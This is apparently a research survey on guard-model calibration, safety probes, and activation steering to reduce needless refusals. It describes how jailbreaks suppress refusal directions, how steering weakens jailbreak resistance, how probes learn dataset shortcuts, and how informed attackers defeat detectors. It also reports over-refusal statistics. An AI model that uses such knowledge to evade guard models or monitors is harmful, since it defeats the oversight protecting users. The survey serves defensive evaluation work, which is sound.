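In October 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the first broad test of calibration in guard models, using nine models and twelve datasets. Six of the models classify prompts as well as replies. Their average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard, and most of the models were overconfident.

The errors were also lopsided. On WildGuardMix, a mixture of synthetic, real and annotator-written prompts, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe prompts but missed 60.9% of unsafe ones. A lower threshold would have caught more unsafe prompts, but without an AUROC we can't tell how many safe prompts it would also have blocked.

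Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections. With two classes, each one is a simple change to *z*, the logit of the harmfulness score.

| Method | Corrected logit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | *z / T* | Labelled prompts to fit *T* |
| Contextual calibration | *z − z₀*, where *z₀* is the logit for a blank input | One run on a blank input |
| Batch calibration | *z − ln(m / (1 − m))*, where *m* is the average score in a batch | A batch of unlabelled prompts |

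None of these changes the order of prompts within a batch.

Temperature scaling did little to improve calibration. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature, *T*, on XSTest because they didn't have a labelled validation set for every dataset. Llama Guard's ECE on HarmBench fell only from 68.1% to 66.7%. The HarmBench test contained 239 harmful prompts and no safe ones. Llama Guard had classified 49.8% of the prompts as safe, and adjusting *T* can't change those classifications.

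The choice of calibration data explains part of the weak result. On WildGuardMix, the temperature fitted to XSTest reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted to just 100 prompts from WildGuardMix's training set reduced it to 19.9%. For replies, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one fitted to matching data lowered it to 8.6%.

Contextual calibration is meant to remove a model's bias towards one answer, which it estimates by giving the model an input with no content. When that input is a single space, WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5%. The correction therefore multiplies every prompt's odds of harm by 0.995/0.005 = 199, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.005 on the original ones.

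This method works well when every prompt is harmful. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but it rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe. The main problem is that the method treats WildGuard's confidence that a blank message is safe as a bias, even though a blank message is safe.

The other five models leaned less heavily towards "safe" or were worse calibrated to begin with, and contextual calibration reduced their average ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. On replies, it made seven of the nine models worse.

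Batch calibration has a similar flaw. It assumes that a high average score reflects the model's bias, but the batch may contain many harmful prompts. A burst of harmful requests would therefore lower the corrected score of each one. Suppose every prompt in a batch is harmful and the guard model correctly scores each at 0.90. The average is also 0.90, so subtracting the average logit from each prompt's logit leaves zero, and every score becomes 0.50.

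The opposite happens when harmful prompts are rare. If 5% of a batch is harmful, and the guard model gives harmful prompts 0.90 and harmless ones 0.05, the average score is 0.0925, and the correction raises the harmless prompts from 0.05 to 0.34. The label-shift correction of Alexandari and colleagues would instead lower the scores, because it treats a falling share of harmful requests as evidence that any given request is less likely to be harmful.

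Liu and colleagues suspected that label shift caused batch calibration's poor results, and the differences between datasets are consistent with that. On HarmBench, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 8.8% to 23.3% and WildGuard's from 6.3% to 30.6%. On XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, it lowered WildGuard's ECE from 5.0% to 3.8%.

All three corrections also left large errors on jailbreaks. WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on these prompts fell only to 34.3% with temperature scaling and 26.2% with contextual calibration. Across the six models, the average ECE was 50.8% before correction. It fell to 49.1% with temperature scaling and 43.9% with contextual calibration, and rose to 54.2% with batch calibration. (The starting average of 54.0% printed in the paper leaves out WildGuard.)

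The same six models had an average ECE of only about 20% when they classified the replies to those jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the prompt more than it changes the reply. The results still varied with the model that wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala, but some of that difference is probably noise because there were about 60 replies from each.

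### Newer guard models

Accuracy still doesn't guarantee calibration in newer guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well a text fits each class instead of predicting the label directly. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE on held-out benchmarks was 8.75%, the lowest of the models tested. Qwen3Guard ranked prompts very well but had a much higher ECE, and it made more wrong decisions than LLaDA-Guard with over 90% confidence. An operator could in principle fix much of this by rescaling Qwen3Guard's scores, since they already rank prompts well.

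*CorrectGuard* (2026) shows even more clearly that scores can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. It tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct. On unseen datasets, the best pairing of model and guardrail still had an ECE of 20.6%, but AUROC stayed high for all pairings.

### Predicting harm from the first ten tokens

The most impressive calibration results come from *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the first few tokens of a reply to predict how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. To create a training example, the researchers stop the main model after a few tokens and sample 16 completions. A judge model labels each one, and the fraction labeled unsafe becomes the correct score. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the score is 0.25.

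The guard model, usually a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, learns to predict this number from the prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each step. It doesn't need the main model's hidden states, so the same guard can monitor different models.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three main models and three sets of prompts. Its average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 13.1% for the best of 13 alternatives, and its average Brier score was 0.029, compared with 0.142. But the comparison favours ProbGuard because it was the only method trained to predict the share of unsafe continuations. Llama Guard, for example, was trained to classify existing text. The same kind of judge also produced the target scores in both training and testing, so a consistent mistake by the judge would not count as an error.

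ProbGuard transferred well to new main models. After training on output from Qwen3 8B alone, it had an ECE of 2.5% on Qwen3, 2.8% on Llama 3 and 0.7% on Gemma 2, using prompts from the PKU safety dataset. The token probabilities seem to have contributed little, since a version that saw only the tokens the model chose had ECEs of 1.8%, 4.1% and 0.6%. Most of ProbGuard's advantage therefore probably comes from its training target.

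Huang and colleagues tested calibration on new prompts, but these came from the same three collections as the training prompts. They also did not vary the share of harmful requests, the change that made batch calibration fail.

The jailbreak test shifted the prompts further. Huang and colleagues set each method's threshold on PKU prompts, then applied it to six published attacks on Qwen3 8B, with 100 goals from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench for each attack. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 54% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8% and 0.7% after ten tokens, and Llama Guard 3 reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%.

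This is good evidence that ProbGuard's threshold still catches known attacks on new harmful prompts. It's weaker evidence that the threshold was set correctly, because Huang and colleagues don't report the share of harmless replies it would have stopped. A threshold that was far too low would have produced the same success rates. They also don't describe any of the six attacks as adapted to ProbGuard. The attacks were designed to make a model comply, and an attacker who knew about the guard would also have to get past it.

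### Holding out whole datasets

A probe takes less compute to run than a guard model because it reads activations that the main model computes anyway. Developers often train a probe on a collection of datasets and test it on other examples from the same collection. But many safety datasets contain only harmful or only harmless text, so a probe can score well on this test without learning anything about harm. It might instead learn that anything formatted like an office email is harmless.

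In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. The study uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary conversations and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

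On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed to use the dataset as a shortcut for harmfulness was available.

The 0.912 figure mixes the two kinds of failure. It pools scores from probes trained on slightly different data and tested on different datasets. If one held-out dataset gets higher scores overall than another, pooled AUROC can fall even if the ranking within each dataset is perfect. Results for individual datasets are more informative:

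- On deepset, a prompt-injection dataset, the best threshold was 0.01. Using 0.5 instead cost about 8 points of F1, so a new threshold would recover a good deal.
- On jayavibhav, also a prompt-injection dataset, the best threshold was 0.73, but using 0.5 cost less than one point. Accuracy had still dropped from 94.5% on familiar data to 69.1%, so most of the damage was to the ranking.
- On BIPIA, AUROC was only 0.655. The best threshold was again 0.01, but this says little about calibration. About 95% of BIPIA is malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.98.

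To use these thresholds, an operator would have to know which dataset the incoming traffic resembled. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier generalise better, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate removes the effect of badly placed thresholds. At 3% false alarms on harmless datasets, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%. The probe caught more jailbreaks (55.6% versus 28.9%) and more instructions hidden in outside content (60.4% versus 27.4%). Neither detector ranks every kind of attack well, and adjusting their thresholds would not change that.

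The collapse can be much worse when the training data are narrow. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. On HarmBench and AdvBench, they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts, even though they correctly classified 79% to 95% of a new harmless dataset.

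Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts to break the original pattern, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%, because the probes had mostly learned the form of the instruction.

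Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold, so their HarmBench result alone can't show whether the probes stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or the threshold was in the wrong place. The replacement test suggests that the ranking failed. The probes already flagged most harmless prompts written in the same form, and lowering the threshold to catch more of the missed harmful prompts would flag even more of them. By contrast, three of the underlying models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether the HarmBench prompts were harmful.

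### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Security staff who analyse malware use much of the same vocabulary as criminals who want to deploy it. A probe that recognises dangerous topics will give both a high score, and a test that compares malware requests with cookery questions won't reveal the problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) addresses this with 450 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form.

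Schwarz first fitted a probe for each of five models, using harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The probe scores a request by how far its activations lie along the direction from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. Schwarz set the threshold at the 5th percentile of scores for 100 other harmful requests, which should catch about 95% of harmful requests, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the matched pairs.

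The table shows results for the main set of 70 pairs. "Error" is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, so blocking everything gives 50%. For the last column, Schwarz kept the old scores but chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

| Model | AUROC, broad → matched | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Error, old threshold | Error, new threshold |
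|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 → 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 → 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 → 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 → 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 → 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 37% | 23% |

Both kinds of failure occur here, and we can separate them. Moving the threshold removes 14 to 21 percentage points of error. The remaining error of 23% to 33% comes mainly from overlap between harmful and harmless scores, which no single threshold can eliminate.

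At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so the test did not reveal the problem. A low block rate on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a probe will allow a security analyst's harmless questions. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the same XSTest prompts, so the results also depend heavily on the probe's training and threshold.

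The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but a refusal system has to judge each request without its partner for comparison. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.8 and 0.7 in a pair about malware, and 0.4 and 0.3 in a pair about fraud. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both malware requests and answers both fraud requests. Separate thresholds of 0.75 for malware and 0.35 for fraud would get all four right, if the system could reliably identify the topic.

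Three more flexible kinds of probe, trained on the same broad data, had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Schwarz set their thresholds by the same rule, so an operator who aims to catch 95% of harmful requests in old data could still block many harmless requests or miss many harmful ones in new data.

Better training data can recover the lost ranking. Probes trained on some of the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others, with an error of 4% to 11%. They reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. The activations may not be needed, since a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 0.955 after training on the pairs.

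Labels from the pairs weren't strictly necessary, either. Schwarz also fitted two kinds of probe to about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the pairs. AUROC on the main set was between 0.943 and 0.974. Thresholds set on other requests from the same collection caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. But on the other three sets of pairs, the same thresholds caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests. More varied training data restored most of the ranking accuracy, but the right threshold still varied between sets.

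Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them, so they may not resemble what real analysts and criminals ask. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels, and leaving out the disputed pairs barely changed the results. The requests were also fixed in advance, and nobody tried to reword a harmful one to lower its score.

### Improving the ranking with a prompt

If a probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, an operator can get a better score with little extra compute by changing what the model is doing when the probe reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original message, so the user sees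 no difference.

David and Fomin tested this on 13 benchmarks and three models, again holding out one dataset at a time. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B. The improvement also appeared in probes that combine activations from many tokens, the type Google uses in production.

Oddly, the instruction worked about as well when it asked the model to choose between "A" and "B" without saying what they meant, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean gave no gain for Llama. Asking for a classification seems to make some models represent malicious inputs from different datasets more similarly, though David and Fomin don't know why.

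David and Fomin describe the gain as an improvement in ranking, not as recalibration. The distinction matters in practice because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system may only tolerate false alarms on about 1% of harmless requests. At that false-alarm rate, naming the real categories did make a difference. On Llama, it raised the average share of malicious prompts caught from 31% to 51%, while the empty labels reduced it to 22%. With the real categories, the average was 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen.

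These averages hide large differences between datasets. With the real categories, Llama's probe caught 94.4% of AdvBench, but Qwen's probe caught only 0.5% of Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a hidden password. Qwen's AUROC on Mosscap was 0.902, so most of the attacks scored higher than most of the harmless prompts. But almost none passed the threshold, which had to be high enough that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it.

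Rescaling can't improve that 0.5%, because the test already sets the threshold to produce exactly 1% false alarms. An operator would have to estimate that threshold from earlier harmless traffic and could easily do worse. The benchmarks consist of single chat messages, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents that read tool output.

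## Does reducing needless refusals weaken resistance to jailbreaks?

A correction can make a model answer more harmless requests, leave its refusals of plainly harmful ones almost intact, and still make the model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found this pattern with five activation-steering methods in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026). None of the twelve earlier steering papers and benchmarks they reviewed had checked for it.

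### From one refusal direction to two

Much of this work builds on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared harmful with harmless instructions and found a single direction that controlled refusals in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

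If all refusals depend on one direction, an operator can't remove only the needless ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to find a second direction, *w*, by comparing harmless requests that sound dangerous with ordinary harmless requests. Removing *w* from Llama 2 7B raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts it answered from 14.8% to 100%, but also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2.3% to 46.1%.

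Their solution, partial orthogonalisation, takes out the part of *w* that points along the genuine refusal direction, *v*, before removing anything from the model. If *v* has length one, the formula is

*w′ = w − λ(v·w)v*.

With *λ* = 1, *w′* is at right angles to *v*, so removing *w′* doesn't change a hidden state's component along *v*. A lower *λ* leaves some overlap between *w′* and *v*.

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, the first along *v*, and *w* = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request has the state (3, 1). Removing *w* cuts the first coordinate from 3 to 1.44. Removing *w′* instead cuts it to 2.30 with *λ* = 0.5 and leaves it at 3 with *λ* = 1.

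With *λ* = 1, Llama 2 7B answered 65.6% of the OR-Bench prompts and only 3.1% of the harmful requests. It still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, but gave instructions at *λ* = 0.6. Lowering *λ* from 1 to 0.8 raised the share of OR-Bench prompts it answered to 89.8%, but also raised the share of harmful requests it answered on JailbreakBench, a separate test set, from 5% to 9%.

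Across five models, full orthogonalisation raised the answer rate by 13 to 51 percentage points on OR-Bench and by at most two on JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues used only plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench and didn't test any jailbreaks.

The two-coordinate example shows how a jailbreak could get through. Suppose the model refuses whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Removing *w′* with *λ* = 1 sets the second coordinate to zero.

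| Request | State before | Decision before | State after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain words | (3, 1) | Refuse | (3, 0) | Refuse |
| Harmless but alarming | (0.5, 1.2) | Refuse | (0.5, 0) | Answer |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | (0.8, 1) | Refuse | (0.8, 0) | Answer |

The method protects the first coordinate, but the jailbreak has already lowered it, so the refusal depended on the second. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and nobody has shown that partial orthogonalisation fails this way. But the jailbreak's effect on the first coordinate is realistic, because Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of jailbreak, a string of text added to the end of a request, suppresses the refusal direction.

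### Five methods against existing jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé compared partial orthogonalisation with four methods that add a vector to the hidden state. The first uses the difference between average hidden states, and the second uses the weights of a linear probe. The third, a supervised steering vector, is trained directly to make the desired replies more likely. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines the linear probe's training objective with that of the supervised steering vector.

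Each method was fitted on 256 examples and its settings were chosen on another 100, with no jailbreaks in either set. In the main experiment, the training data for the four additive methods also included harmful requests paired with refusals, as an explicit constraint to keep those refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has such a constraint built in.

The tests covered general ability, 100 plain harmful requests, and 2,500 prompts that each put one of 25 existing jailbreaks before a request of the same kind. The safety score is one minus the harm score that Llama Guard 2 gave the replies. The table shows each score before steering, then the range across the five methods.

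| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.22–1.00 | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.50–0.90 | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 → 0.66–0.95 | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 → 0.50–0.55 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

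The methods mostly preserved general ability. The main exception was the supervised vector, which cut Qwen's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33. It was also the only method that failed to reduce over-refusal on OR-Bench, where it made Llama 8B refuse more.

Goyal and Daumé report that jailbreak robustness fell by 35% to 55% on Llama 8B (19 to 30 percentage points), 20% to 30% on Qwen (12 to 18 points), 8% to 16% on Llama 3B (8 to 15 points) and 17% to 27% on Gemma (10 to 16 points). The percentages are relative to the starting score, so the largest drop on Llama 8B, from 0.55 to 0.25, is 55% or 30 points. The Qwen figures exclude the supervised vector, which lost only 5 points.

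Llama 3B's harm score on jailbreaks at least doubled, from 0.08 to between 0.16 and 0.23, while Llama 8B's rose from 0.45 to at most 0.75, which is less than double. Llama 3B looks the least affected in relative terms, with a drop of 8% to 16% in its safety score, only because that score started so high. These percentages therefore understate the risk to an operator with a robust model.

Tests on plain harmful requests barely revealed these losses. On Gemma, all five methods raised safety on plain requests by 4 points but lowered it on jailbreaks by 10 to 16. An operator who tested only plain requests would have concluded that steering made the model safer.

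The explicit constraint did little to help. Goyal and Daumé ran the four additive methods with and without it. For three of them, the average loss on jailbreaks was about 17 points either way. For the supervised vector, the constraint reduced the average loss from about 22 points to 12, but it also reduced the average increase in OR-Bench answers from 30 points to close to zero.

Partial orthogonalisation best balanced answering harmless prompts against resisting jailbreaks on these tests. Averaged over the four models, it raised the answer rate on OR-Bench by 35 points, more than any other method. It lowered jailbreak safety by 14 points, compared with 16 to 19 for the three additive methods that worked. It did slightly worse than those three on PHTest, which supplied the harmless training prompts that sound harmful, so its overall advantage was smaller than these figures suggest.

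These results show a failure under distribution shift even without an adaptive attacker, because the jailbreaks came from an existing collection and nobody rewrote them to exploit the steering. The 2,500 combinations use only 25 jailbreaks, so they are far from independent, and small differences between methods could change with another selection of jailbreaks. The overall decline is better supported, since jailbreak safety fell in all 20 pairings of model and method.

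Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found an effect in the same direction with stronger attacks in *Steering Externalities*. They fitted a compliance vector on 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of an answer. On Gemma 7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. Llama 3 8B refused only 2% to begin with, so it had little room to improve.

The researchers then ran automated attacks using the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The attacking programs could see only the steered model's replies and used them to revise each prompt. Steering raised attack success on all three models tested, in some cases to nearly 99%. The attacks weren't designed to defeat steering specifically.

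### Do needless and warranted refusals share a direction?

To explain the loss, Goyal and Daumé plotted the model's hidden states for different kinds of request in two dimensions. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Goyal and Daumé argue that a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones with jailbreaks.

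The four additive methods use the same vector for every request, so the explanation must also cover why resistance to jailbreaks weakens most. A plain harmful request gets the same push as a jailbreak but starts further from the point at which the model would answer. The steering could therefore act like a change in the refusal threshold, which would reduce refusals of jailbreaks most because so many of them are close to that threshold.

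The linear probe's results on Llama 8B fit this account closely. OR-Bench answers rose from 43% to 75%, safety on plain requests fell from 0.97 to 0.87, and safety on jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to 0.25. On the *z* scale from signal detection theory, these changes are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.80. If we treat the safety scores as refusal rates, moving one threshold by about 0.8 would produce all three. Safety fell three times as many points on jailbreaks as on plain requests because the same threshold shift changes a rate near 50% more than one near 100%.

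A single threshold can't explain every result. On Gemma, safety rose on plain requests but fell on jailbreaks, which can't happen if steering only moves one threshold. With the supervised vector, Llama 8B's answer rate on OR-Bench fell by 21 points, yet its jailbreak safety also fell by 19 points.

Needless and warranted refusals may also overlap inside the model, so that weakening one weakens the other. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B using legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a dangerous question. The average direction for needless refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The direction for needless refusals also varied from task to task.

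Removing the general refusal direction cut needless refusals from 55% to 25% and warranted ones from 65% to 20%. The partial overlap was enough to reduce both, but warranted refusals fell more.

The overlap between needless and warranted refusals seems to depend heavily on the model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived a direction from needless refusals and removed it from three models. This reversed 73.5% of warranted refusals on Qwen 7B, 32.9% on Llama 3 8B and 4.0% on Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of 11 kinds of refusal reversed 70% to 87% on all three models, so the kinds also appear to share a common core.

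Joad and colleagues also added each of the 11 directions separately and found nearly the same tradeoff between correct and needless refusals. This evidence is weaker because, at the strengths in their main results, most directions made the models refuse at least 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for differences to appear.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

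Even if refusals share a direction, the model may still represent which requests are harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that ends the user's turn. Some harmless requests that the model refused were still represented as harmless at the last token of the instruction.

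To separate the causal effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged.

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, since a mere push towards refusal would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction might make the model say "No" whether or not its judgement had changed. On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the work was posted as *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked whether the direction was simply producing the word "No". The researchers replied that it mostly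 encodes a shallow signal to output refusal words.

Later work on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the model's harmfulness and refusal directions.

This separation suggests why steering and jailbreaks might compound each other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without changing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. Steering against over-refusal also reduces the refusal signal. A model that barely refuses a request after one reduction may comply after both, even though it still represents the request as harmful.

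But similar failures occur with steering vectors unrelated to refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering a model to format its replies as JSON also weakened its safeguards. They attribute this to the first few words of the reply, where a vector that favours a structured opening makes an apology less likely.

Goyal and Daumé saw a comparable loss when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage instead of remembered facts. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the passage was misleading but barely changed when there was no passage. Shared refusal directions can't explain that result. They probably account for part of the jailbreak problem, and the rest may come from fitting a vector on a narrow set of inputs and then applying it to all inputs.

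### Methods that report a better tradeoff

Several 2026 methods try to reduce over-refusal without weakening resistance to jailbreaks, but their tests are inconclusive. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vector that increases refusals and then optimises it. On harmful prompts, the optimised vector should have the same effect on later hidden states as the original. On harmless prompts, it should leave those states unchanged.

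On Qwen2.5 7B, the optimised vector raised full answers to harmless prompts from 56% to 61% and lowered attack success from 32.5% to 27.5%, compared with the unsteered model. Both improvements are smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly seven to eight points with about 320 prompts in each test. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 25% to 20%, but full answers to harmless prompts also fell, from 44% to 41%. The attack prompts were HarmBench's direct requests, without jailbreaks, so they couldn't have revealed the failure that Goyal and Daumé found.

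Maskey and colleagues tested a method that steers differently for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. It eliminated needless refusals in their small sample of about 50, but warranted refusals also fell, from 65% to 30%. They recommend using such methods only where the developer is highly confident the task is benign. An attacker would therefore have a reason to present a harmful request as one of the approved tasks, but the study doesn't test this.

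Two other approaches retrain the model, so they aren't post-hoc corrections. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that training on harmless requests that resemble the phrases that set off refusals greatly reduced over-refusal while preserving strong jailbreak defences. Its evaluation relied mainly on rules and keywords, the same weakness as in the ELS tests. *HARC* (2026) describes fine-tuning that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that the model should refuse more reliably when it recognises harm.

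An operator who can't retrain the model could read its harmfulness signal directly and use it to decide which refusals to keep. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. That makes it a promising check on steering, but it depends on jailbreaks leaving the harmfulness signal intact, and *HARC* reports that they can suppress both that signal and the refusal signal.

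## What did research on image classifiers find about defences added after training?

Image researchers had already tried many defences that, like Latent Guard, work only if attackers don't alter a particular signal. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. From about 2017, researchers proposed dozens of ways to detect such images or undo the changes, many of them without changing the classifier's weights. Most of these defences failed when other researchers attacked them.

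The later studies mostly measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. They also limit how much the attacker may change each image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

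Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- An attacker with no knowledge doesn't know that there is a detector.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters as well.

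Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. When Carlini and Wagner knew how the detectors worked, they got past all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped substantially but only on simple datasets.

The detector most like a probe, a small network that read the classifier's hidden layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector defeated it completely. The changes to the images had to be 34% larger than without the detector, but they were still invisible.

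Hiding a detector's parameters didn't help much. For one detector, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as for a classifier with no detector.

Another detector worked on MNIST only because of a quirk in that dataset. The borders of its handwritten-digit images are almost always black, and standard attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, the detector could not distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Wang and colleagues' probes had a similar flaw, since they learned the form of harmful instructions instead of their content.

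The most resilient detector randomly switched off parts of the network and flagged images whose classification kept changing. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of the detector failed, because it still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their search was optimising an unsuitable quantity, and after replacing that quantity they fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the alterations had to be about five times as large, but they were still invisible. Stopping after the first attack would have made the detector look far stronger than it was.

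### Defences that hide the gradient

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then uses the gradient to search for an image that fools the classifier, altering the original in many small steps. A defence can disrupt this search by adding randomness, a very long computation, or an operation that has no usable gradient. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them.

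Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed that their defence withstood an attacker with full access, but none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

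One of the seven defences replaced each colour value with a string of zeros and ones. Its developers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training (training a classifier on adversarial examples). A better attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

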